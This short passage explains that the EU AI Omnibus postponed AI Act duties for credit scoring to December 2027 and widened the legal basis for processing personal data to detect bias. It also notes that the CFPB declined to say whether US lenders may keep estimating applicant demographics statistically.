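These duties don't yet apply to credit scoring. According to the National Law Review, they were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date.

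The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Without knowing which group each applicant belongs to, a lender can't compare groups on even the simplest measure, approval rates, let alone on error rates. In the United States, some lenders estimate the make-up of their applicant pool statistically. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep doing this to check their compliance, but it declined to address the question in the rule.
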